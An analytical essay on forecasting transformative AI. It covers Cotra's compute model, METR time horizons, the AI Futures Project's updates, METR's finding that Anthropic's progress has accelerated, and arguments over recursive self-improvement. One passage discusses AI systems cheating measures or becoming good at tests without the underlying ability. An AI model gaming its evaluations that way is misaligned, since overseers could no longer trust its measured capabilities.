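Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, also for Open Philanthropy, used an estimate of cost instead of a record of failures. It estimated how much computation would be enough to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it. The affordable amount in year t is:

A(t) = S(t) × H(t) × E(t)

S is the amount a developer would spend on one training run, H is the number of calculations a dollar buys, and E is the gain in efficiency from better algorithms since 2020. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year that A(t) reaches R, the required amount.

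Forecasters can extrapolate spending, prices and efficiency from past trends, but they have to guess R, the amount of computation needed for training. Cotra used biology to put limits on it. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the first thirty years or so of life. A rough estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history is 10⁴¹. If the affordable amount of computation grew tenfold every four years, the evolutionary estimate would give a date 68 years later than the lifetime estimate. Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of 5% and the evolutionary one 10%. Most of the rest went to estimates in between, which were based on a hypothetical neural network comparable to the brain and differed in how much training it would need. The median date was around 2050. The weights are Cotra's subjective probabilities, and someone else could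 use the same equation with different weights and get a date decades away.

In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research now seemed enough to transform the world, which lowers R. More recently Cotra has relied on direct measurements of AI's abilities. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. METR then estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours at that rate, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the January forecast much too conservative.

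### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR finds time horizons by comparing AI systems with skilled people on the same work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers over a hundred software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert needs. METR fits a curve for the chance that an AI system succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

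Here h is the 50% horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

To extrapolate, a forecaster needs the present horizon H₀, a target H₁ and a doubling time D. The wait is:

T = D × log₂(H₁ / H₀)

In spring 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. A common target, 2,000 hours or about a year of full-time work, is 9.3 doublings away. AI would reach it in mid-2029 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in late 2031 if it doubles every seven.

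Doubling times of four and seven months both have support. METR's original estimate was seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised test, gives growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post also gives a reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers have rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Once this spending takes up a large share of the computing budget, it can't keep growing faster than the budget itself. If the doubling time were four months until the end of 2027 and seven months afterwards, AI would reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours in mid-2030.

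The trend could also speed up. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach a 2,000-hour horizon in mid-2028. An unlimited number of doublings would take only 40 months, so AI would reach a horizon of any length by late 2029. The existing data can neither confirm nor rule out such a curve, and assuming one largely commits a forecaster to an early date.

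Errors in the measurements make a fairly small difference. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at the faster pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

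A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens extrapolations that rely on the years when the best systems' horizons were in that range. But horizons doubled faster after leaving that range, so AI's underlying ability may have improved more quickly in the past two years than the usual chart suggests.

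The test is also running out of hard tasks. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate, a range of 3.6 doublings. The interval is so wide because the test has few very long tasks, and many of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

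Forecasters can partly get around this by inferring a horizon from a model's scores on other tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an inferred 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best systems on September 1, 2026, and compares it with records of AI's work inside companies. That horizon is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). With gaps this large, the choice of starting horizon changes the forecast date as much as the choice of doubling time does.

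| Starting point | 80% horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's measurement, spring 2026 | 3.1 hours | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| Inferred from other tests, September 2026 | 26.7 hours | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Work inside OpenAI, autumn 2026 | 12 minutes | 13.3 | Early 2031 | Mid-2034 |

Even the last row may be optimistic, since Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than these doubling times imply. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, but for the same model, the inferred horizon is still 33 times OpenAI's internal one. Real work also includes tasks that are unclear or impossible. If nobody could complete a quarter of the short requests in a company's records, no AI system could have an 80% horizon of even a few minutes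 there. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can reliably do in a company, but weaker evidence about how long it will take to close the gap.

### The AI Futures Model

Extending a trend leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project built its model, first published in December 2025, to include this possibility. The model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better software. In the simulation, more capable AI writes more of a company's code and chooses better experiments, so the software improves faster and the next AI is even more capable.

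The first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows how much effective compute an AC requires, and the project originally inferred it from METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of these horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an AC would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple extrapolation from a 3.1-hour horizon, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings a one-year horizon forward by 14 months, and his lower requirement brings AC forward by another six. In the full model, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to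 mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

By August the group considered the time-horizon method seriously flawed, since it was unclear which horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They preferred coding uplift. In its simplest form, the extra speed, u − 1, doubles at a constant rate until uplift reaches the level of an AC:

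T = D × log₂((u_AC − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an AC uplift of 20. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Each of the other rows below changes one input, using a value the group mentions.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift of an AC | Date of AC |
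|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | Autumn 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The present uplift makes the most difference, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and judged it weak evidence, citing its small sample, its wording and research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

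Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates for AC. Their agreement offers only limited reassurance, because each forecaster chose the uncertain inputs for all three methods and may have found values more plausible when they fit an existing opinion. The three forecasters' final answers, which assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, also differed a good deal.

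| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same model and have seen the same evidence, but their 90% dates are forty years apart.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

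Less than three months later, the group had better evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to two to three full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

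METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

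Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's guess that AI's own contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress, with other causes probably more important in late 2025. Companies can also improve their models faster by buying more chips, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

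Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

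Doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026) sets out the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

1. Progress comes from computing power and from software, and AI research mainly speeds up software. If software normally provides half of all progress, it must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If it provides two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
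2. Software research needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With no extra computing power, labour must then increase by the square of 2 to 3, or by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months the speedup must be larger to maintain the same pace. Cotra's rough estimate is 10.

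Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12, which is close to Cotra's figure. However, the second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires 21 times the labour if labour's exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.5, but less than 4 times if it is 0.7.

### How the forecast moved to 2027

In November Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings implied AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. A simple calculation gives about the same figure, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Their model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. AI 2027's other predictions had mostly been too early, but in its scenario AI reaches this level of acceleration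 five months later than METR's figures imply it did.

The group then forecast SAR, AI that could replace a company's whole research staff, in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
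| Extending the growth in software research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can cause runaway growth | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last row applies conditioning to a simulation. The group ran the model many times with different inputs, kept the runs that matched METR's finding and took their median date. In most of these runs, AI was already good at choosing experiments, typically about as good as a median researcher, so SAR came quickly. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later, because AI's effect had to grow more slowly than it did in most of those runs.

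After considering all the methods, every member of the group expected SAR to arrive during 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI, which can do virtually all cognitive work as well as top experts, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change.

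### How firm the 2027 dates are

The methods in the table give similar dates, but they all rely on data from the past year or so, and most use Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic's unusual year was partly luck, most of these dates are too early for the same reason.

METR's estimate of the acceleration also depends on how one analyses a small number of models. Bot Mutiny reports results from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable analysis choices. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found quite a good fit with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A single jump with no later change of pace did not fit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could still argue for such a jump from public models alone, but not after including METR's data on unreleased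 models.

The share of the acceleration due to AI is a further guess on top of that estimate. The table shows AI's contribution under different assumptions about this share. The lowest share that fits METR's belief that AI caused most of the acceleration is 50%.

| Total acceleration | AI's effect if its share is 80% | AI's effect if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
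| 1.4 (including other developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (central estimate for the index) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If the low end of METR's range is right, the speed-up is unsurprising and gives little reason to change a forecast. If the central estimate is right, AI is contributing several times as much extra progress as Greenblatt expected.

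Because the AI Futures Model had given such a high acceleration less than a 4% chance, the group also had to consider that the measurement might be wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that AI's true effect is at least 1.7. She thinks METR would report a result like this 70% of the time if the effect is that large and 10% of the time if it is smaller. The result then raises her probability to only 23%, or to 59% if she lowers the 10% figure to 2%. Keeping only the runs with an acceleration of 1.7 treats the measurement as certain, so the resulting date of February 2027 is probably too early even if the rest of the model is right. The group's own forecast of some time in 2027 is more cautious.

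On the other hand, METR saw evidence that it could not publish, and a company that wanted to exaggerate its progress would have had little reason to redact the strongest signs of it. The surprise is also a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach strong conclusions, and a model that failed to predict the past three months may overestimate or underestimate progress over the next twelve. Sarma and colleagues at RAND had recommended that independent researchers test influential models of this kind by challenging their main assumptions and comparing their predictions with events. The AI Futures Project has made such testing easier by publishing the failed prediction and letting anyone enter their own inputs on its website.

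It is also unclear how far a finding about one company applies to the industry. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the competitors' scores may exaggerate their past abilities and hide some of the acceleration. Whether the finding applies to the whole industry may not matter much for SAR, because only one company has to build it.

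In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to speed up less because research has many other bottlenecks. Its target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, which is a goal rather than a forecast. This researcher would work under human supervision, so it may be less capable than a SAR, yet the target is later than the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a SAR.

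Scores from new models could settle some of this fairly soon. According to dprkay, Anthropic's score on the capabilities index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. After six months, the two rates would produce scores about 7 points apart. Early and later versions of the same Anthropic model seem to differ by less than 2 points, so a return to the old pace should be detectable by the middle of 2027. Separating AI's contribution from other influences on the pace would still require the kind of internal data that Anthropic redacted.

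## Arguments for arrival within years or within decades

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said it was most of a decade away. Two weeks later he interviewed Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose median date for full automation is 2040. By then METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before was public, so the two dates differ mostly because people reason differently from such evidence.

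### The case for early dates

Nobody knows how much computing power advanced AI requires, but developers are increasing the amount they use much faster than in the past, so they are more likely to reach the required amount in any given year than earlier developers were. The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument in a 2023 interview with Patel, saying that computing power for machine learning was growing about four times as fast as it had for most of AI's history.

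To turn the argument into a timeline, suppose a forecaster thinks the effective compute required is equally likely to lie within each of the next ten tenfold increases. If it grows tenfold every year from the end of 2026, her probability of arrival rises by 10 percentage points a year and her median arrival date is the end of 2031. If growth slows after three years to tenfold every four years, she is at 30% at the end of 2029 and doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2037.

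Growth in inputs has to slow at some point. If a training run cost $1 billion in 2026 and the price tripled every year, a run in 2035 would cost about $20 trillion, or roughly two-thirds of what the US economy now produces in a year. The argument from inputs therefore supports a fairly high probability of arrival in each of the next few years and a lower yearly probability after that. Someone who accepts it should move her median arrival date later if the early 2030s pass without advanced AI.

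A second argument is that AI can keep progress going without such growth in spending. AI already does a large share of AI research, and more capable AI will do more of it, so each improvement should make the next one come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good called this loop an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and it is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Patel supports the argument with figures from two companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. The OpenAI figure is weaker evidence because it measures how much researchers used AI, not what they achieved with it.

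Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks people read too much into the Anthropic figure. In a note from September 2026, he argued that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress or start an intelligence explosion. He cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and where it is unclear how much better off their users are. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

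In an assessment published after Narayanan's note, METR concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration. That conclusion weakens part of this reply, but METR did not find that the acceleration would sustain itself. Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether it would. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will set off a long feedback loop using a fixed stock of computing power and real-world data, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

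A simple calculation shows why they can differ so much. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the speed of research by s, while the effort needed for the next doubling is e times as large as for the last one. Each doubling then takes e/s times as long as the one before. If the first takes T₁, the time for n doublings is:

T = T₁ × ((e/s)ⁿ − 1) / (e/s − 1)

The table uses invented values and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

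| Research speed after each doubling (s) | Effort for the next doubling (e) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 years |
| 1.41 times | 1.5 times | 6.6 years |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 17 years |

The middle row uses Cotra's assumption that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, with the computing power held fixed. Better software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would raise s again. Nobody has measured either number well enough to rule out any of these rows. This seems an equally good reason for Erdil's caution and for not putting the probability close to zero.

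Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Many people, including Patel, had wondered why models that knew so much made no discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. Models now make such discoveries in mathematics, and Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics they are best at, where persistence and wide knowledge help and researchers can test whether an idea works. He cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Douglas may be right, but it is much easier to see which ideas were worth combining after someone has combined them.

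The philosopher Toby Ord replies that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but doesn't think AI companies need those abilities. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas a company mainly wants to know whether a new method produces a better model.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI system can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, offers several measures: how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how quickly a model trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. The prediction test is easy to do and exact, but a model that does better on it can't necessarily run a project for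 a month. The other tests are closer to what people mean by general intelligence, but researchers would need many of them to notice an AI system that had merely become good at the tests.

### The case for late dates

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the results does not rank the factors. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes reasons that panellists wrote in other LEAP surveys. One thought that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". Another expected thousands or even millions of bottlenecks in the economy, which would become visible only once AI had sped up everything around them. Both were explaining why they doubted very rapid progress by 2030, and a journalist picked the quotations, so they don't show how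 common such reasons were or how they apply to 2040.

If recent progress depended on rapid growth in power, chips, data and money, and that growth can't last, progress should slow when it ends. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expects AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, about seven times its share at the time of the survey. The panel therefore expects a great deal of construction rather than an immediate shortage. But another sevenfold increase would take AI to 49% of US electricity, and nobody could build that many power stations and chip factories in a few years.

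Money could run out sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some panellists thought an investment bubble was behind AI companies' high valuations and the rush to build data centres. Others expected AI agents to let companies greatly increase revenue without hiring. The two groups often gave similar forecasts, but a fall in AI share prices would affect those forecasts very differently.

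Data may be less of a constraint than it seems. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, they found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and from artificial data, and AI researchers can do both without experts from other fields. Companies also pay for new data. According to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), a $10 billion industry now hires specialists to build practice tasks for AI. A specialist in company buyouts, for example, would design a simulated deal with documents, spreadsheets and a standard for success. Invertedpassion expects this to produce very uneven abilities, with AI strongest where somebody has built practice tasks.

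In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. For example, self-driving cars have to learn from real failures, so developers must wait for those failures to happen, and people may be unwilling to ride in the cars when they do.

Showing that a system rarely fails takes a minimum amount of testing, however intelligent the system is. If it completes n independent jobs without a serious failure, its developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 jobs, they need about 300,000 jobs without a serious failure, which takes about 300 days at 1,000 jobs a day.

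This argument is strong for cars, medicines and anything else where mistakes do serious damage, but much weaker for AI research, where experiments run inside data centres and a failed one wastes only time and computing power. Christiano, whose forecast appears below, also argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still become so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it. Developers who didn't insist on reliability also wouldn't wait for the 300,000 jobs.

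A new employee gets better over weeks by learning from colleagues and mistakes. Today's AI systems do this badly, even though they start out knowing far more. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, that current systems learn extremely slowly, and that making them larger won't change this. It puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

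Even someone who accepts all the premises would find that number hard to defend. Suppose there is only a 2% chance that researchers find a much better way for AI to learn by 2030, and a 10% chance that AGI would then follow by the end of 2032. This possibility alone adds 0.2%, or 1 in 500, to the probability of AGI by that date.

Patel agrees that weak learning limits present systems, and has argued this for much of the past year and a half. He notes that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he expects AI that is good at AI research to find better ways of learning, and Kokotajlo expects inefficient learning to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates. Their argument holds only if AI can automate research before it learns well on the job. Running a research programme for months may require that kind of learning, in which case people would have to develop it before AI could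 take over the research.

People have tacit knowledge of how to do many things that they can't fully describe, such as calming an angry customer or noticing that an experiment looks wrong. Narayanan expects AI to take over the tasks people understand well enough to specify. Humans would still do the essential work between those tasks that is hard to write down, so they would remain a bottleneck even after AI could do every specified task. One LEAP panellist made a similar point, that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it".

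The companies that build practice tasks are trying to capture this knowledge by hiring the people who have it, but it is too early to know how much of it they can record. Physical work is a separate problem, because robots lag behind software. That lag matters a lot for HLMI but not for SAR or LEAP's definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, notes that Metaculus's definition of AGI includes general robotic abilities. An AI system could therefore do most remote work without meeting that definition. Over the year to February 2026, Metaculus's median moved two years later, to 2033, while many individual forecasters were moving their dates earlier.

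**Slow adoption.** Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label doesn't mean AI will have small effects. They object to treating AI as a separate species or a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent being. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they compare their view with AI 2027 and explain why a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

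Electricity took decades to change how factories worked, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff. If AI follows the same pattern, a system able to do most jobs could exist for years before it did them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that models will probably improve faster with AI's help, but that many barriers to deployment would not disappear just because the models got better.

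Slow adoption is a good reason to expect late dates for mass unemployment or explosive economic growth, but a poor one for SAR, since an AI company can adopt its own system immediately. Narayanan's newest statements allow for this. In a July 2026 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, he argued that the framework is correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), which summarises the talk, gives recursive self-improvement as an example. Narayanan doesn't expect a discontinuity, because he thinks the main bottlenecks lie outside the AI companies. But because his claim is conditional, someone who gives recursive self-improvement a 30% chance this decade could accept his whole account of adoption and apply it to the other 70%.

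### Who changed their minds in November 2026

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, once led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, and recently joined its board. He told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If that yearly chance stayed the same, his median would fall in the summer of 2028. Erdil's estimate of 10–20% over three years is equivalent to about 3–7% a year.

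Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but thought some people were going too far. Unlike the AI Futures Project, he put the probability of SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%, because past observations are noisy and small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates lead to large differences in the date. He would still be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were correcting an old mistake. He pointed out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

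Several sceptics were not persuaded. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's most useful evidence shortly before listing its shares at a hoped-for value of $1.4 trillion. Ramez Naam based his argument on the short time horizons in OpenAI's and Google's internal records. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, recalled that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected. In September, he had already suggested in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any concern about AI.

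| Person | Position in November 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | The companies' present course |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | AI's progress in mathematics, and its likeness to AI research |
| Mowshowitz | SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% | Noisy data and sensitivity to small changes |
| Erdil | About 20% for AI better than any human expert before 2029; full automation in 2040 | Too little evidence for a long software feedback loop |
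| Naam | No date, but doubts that superintelligence is imminent | Records of AI's work inside companies |
| Salvaggio | No date | Redacted evidence and Anthropic's share listing |

The forecasts of early arrival share sources and influence one another, so they should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. Mowshowitz presents Christiano's forecast as a response to METR's report, and Patel's essay cites the report before any other evidence. Thomas Larsen, one of the creators of AI 2027, helped Patel research and write the essay. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström then moved his own dates earlier, to possibly months away, and his *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) cites Christiano's interview as a further reason. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* reports a median for superintelligence that is years away after talking to Kokotajlo and decades away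 after talking to certain sceptics.

The sceptics' arguments also have limits. Anthropic's share listing gives it a motive to exaggerate, but METR's staff saw the redacted evidence. Naam's records come from companies other than the one METR studied.

### Facts, trends and definitions

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The distinction is helpful because few of the people above still dispute the direction. Their remaining disagreements are about present facts, what present trends imply, and which event to put a date on.

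The main factual question is how well AI performs on real research today. Naam has asked Anthropic to publish the kind of task records that OpenAI has released. If those records showed Claude reliably completing tasks of several hours, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI's systems, Naam would have good reason to expect automated research sooner. If Anthropic's figure were also in minutes, Kokotajlo should suspect that something other than AI caused more of the acceleration than METR thought, and move his date later.

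People can agree on all those facts and still disagree about whether more automation will keep speeding up progress. Events in 2027 should test this. Mowshowitz reports an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of that year. Narayanan's distinction between automation and progress will look right if that happens and the models improve no faster than they do now, but wrong if the pace doubles again without a matching increase in computing power.

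Suppose Erdil starts with a 20% chance of a long software feedback loop by the end of 2029 and Kokotajlo starts with 60%. Suppose also that both think the pace will either double a second time or not accelerate further, and that both put the chance of a second doubling at 70% if the loop is coming and 10% if it isn't.

| | Before | After a second doubling | After no further acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
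| Erdil | 20% | 64% | 8% |
| Kokotajlo | 60% | 91% | 33% |

They would still disagree in either case, but both would have moved a long way in the same direction.

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because forecasters are dating different events. Mowshowitz lists several that people call their "timeline", including the creation of a system with particular abilities, its first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Someone could consistently expect SAR in 2028, robots that do most physical work in the late 2030s, and widespread loss of jobs later still. Asking each forecaster for all three dates would show how much they disagree about the same events.

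Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for computer games, and robots will do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If AI had automated AI research by then but robots still couldn't fold laundry, people who argue for late dates based on physical work should stop applying that argument to SAR, and people who expect everything else to follow within months of SAR should allow a longer gap before HLMI.

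## How a technical route enters a timeline estimate

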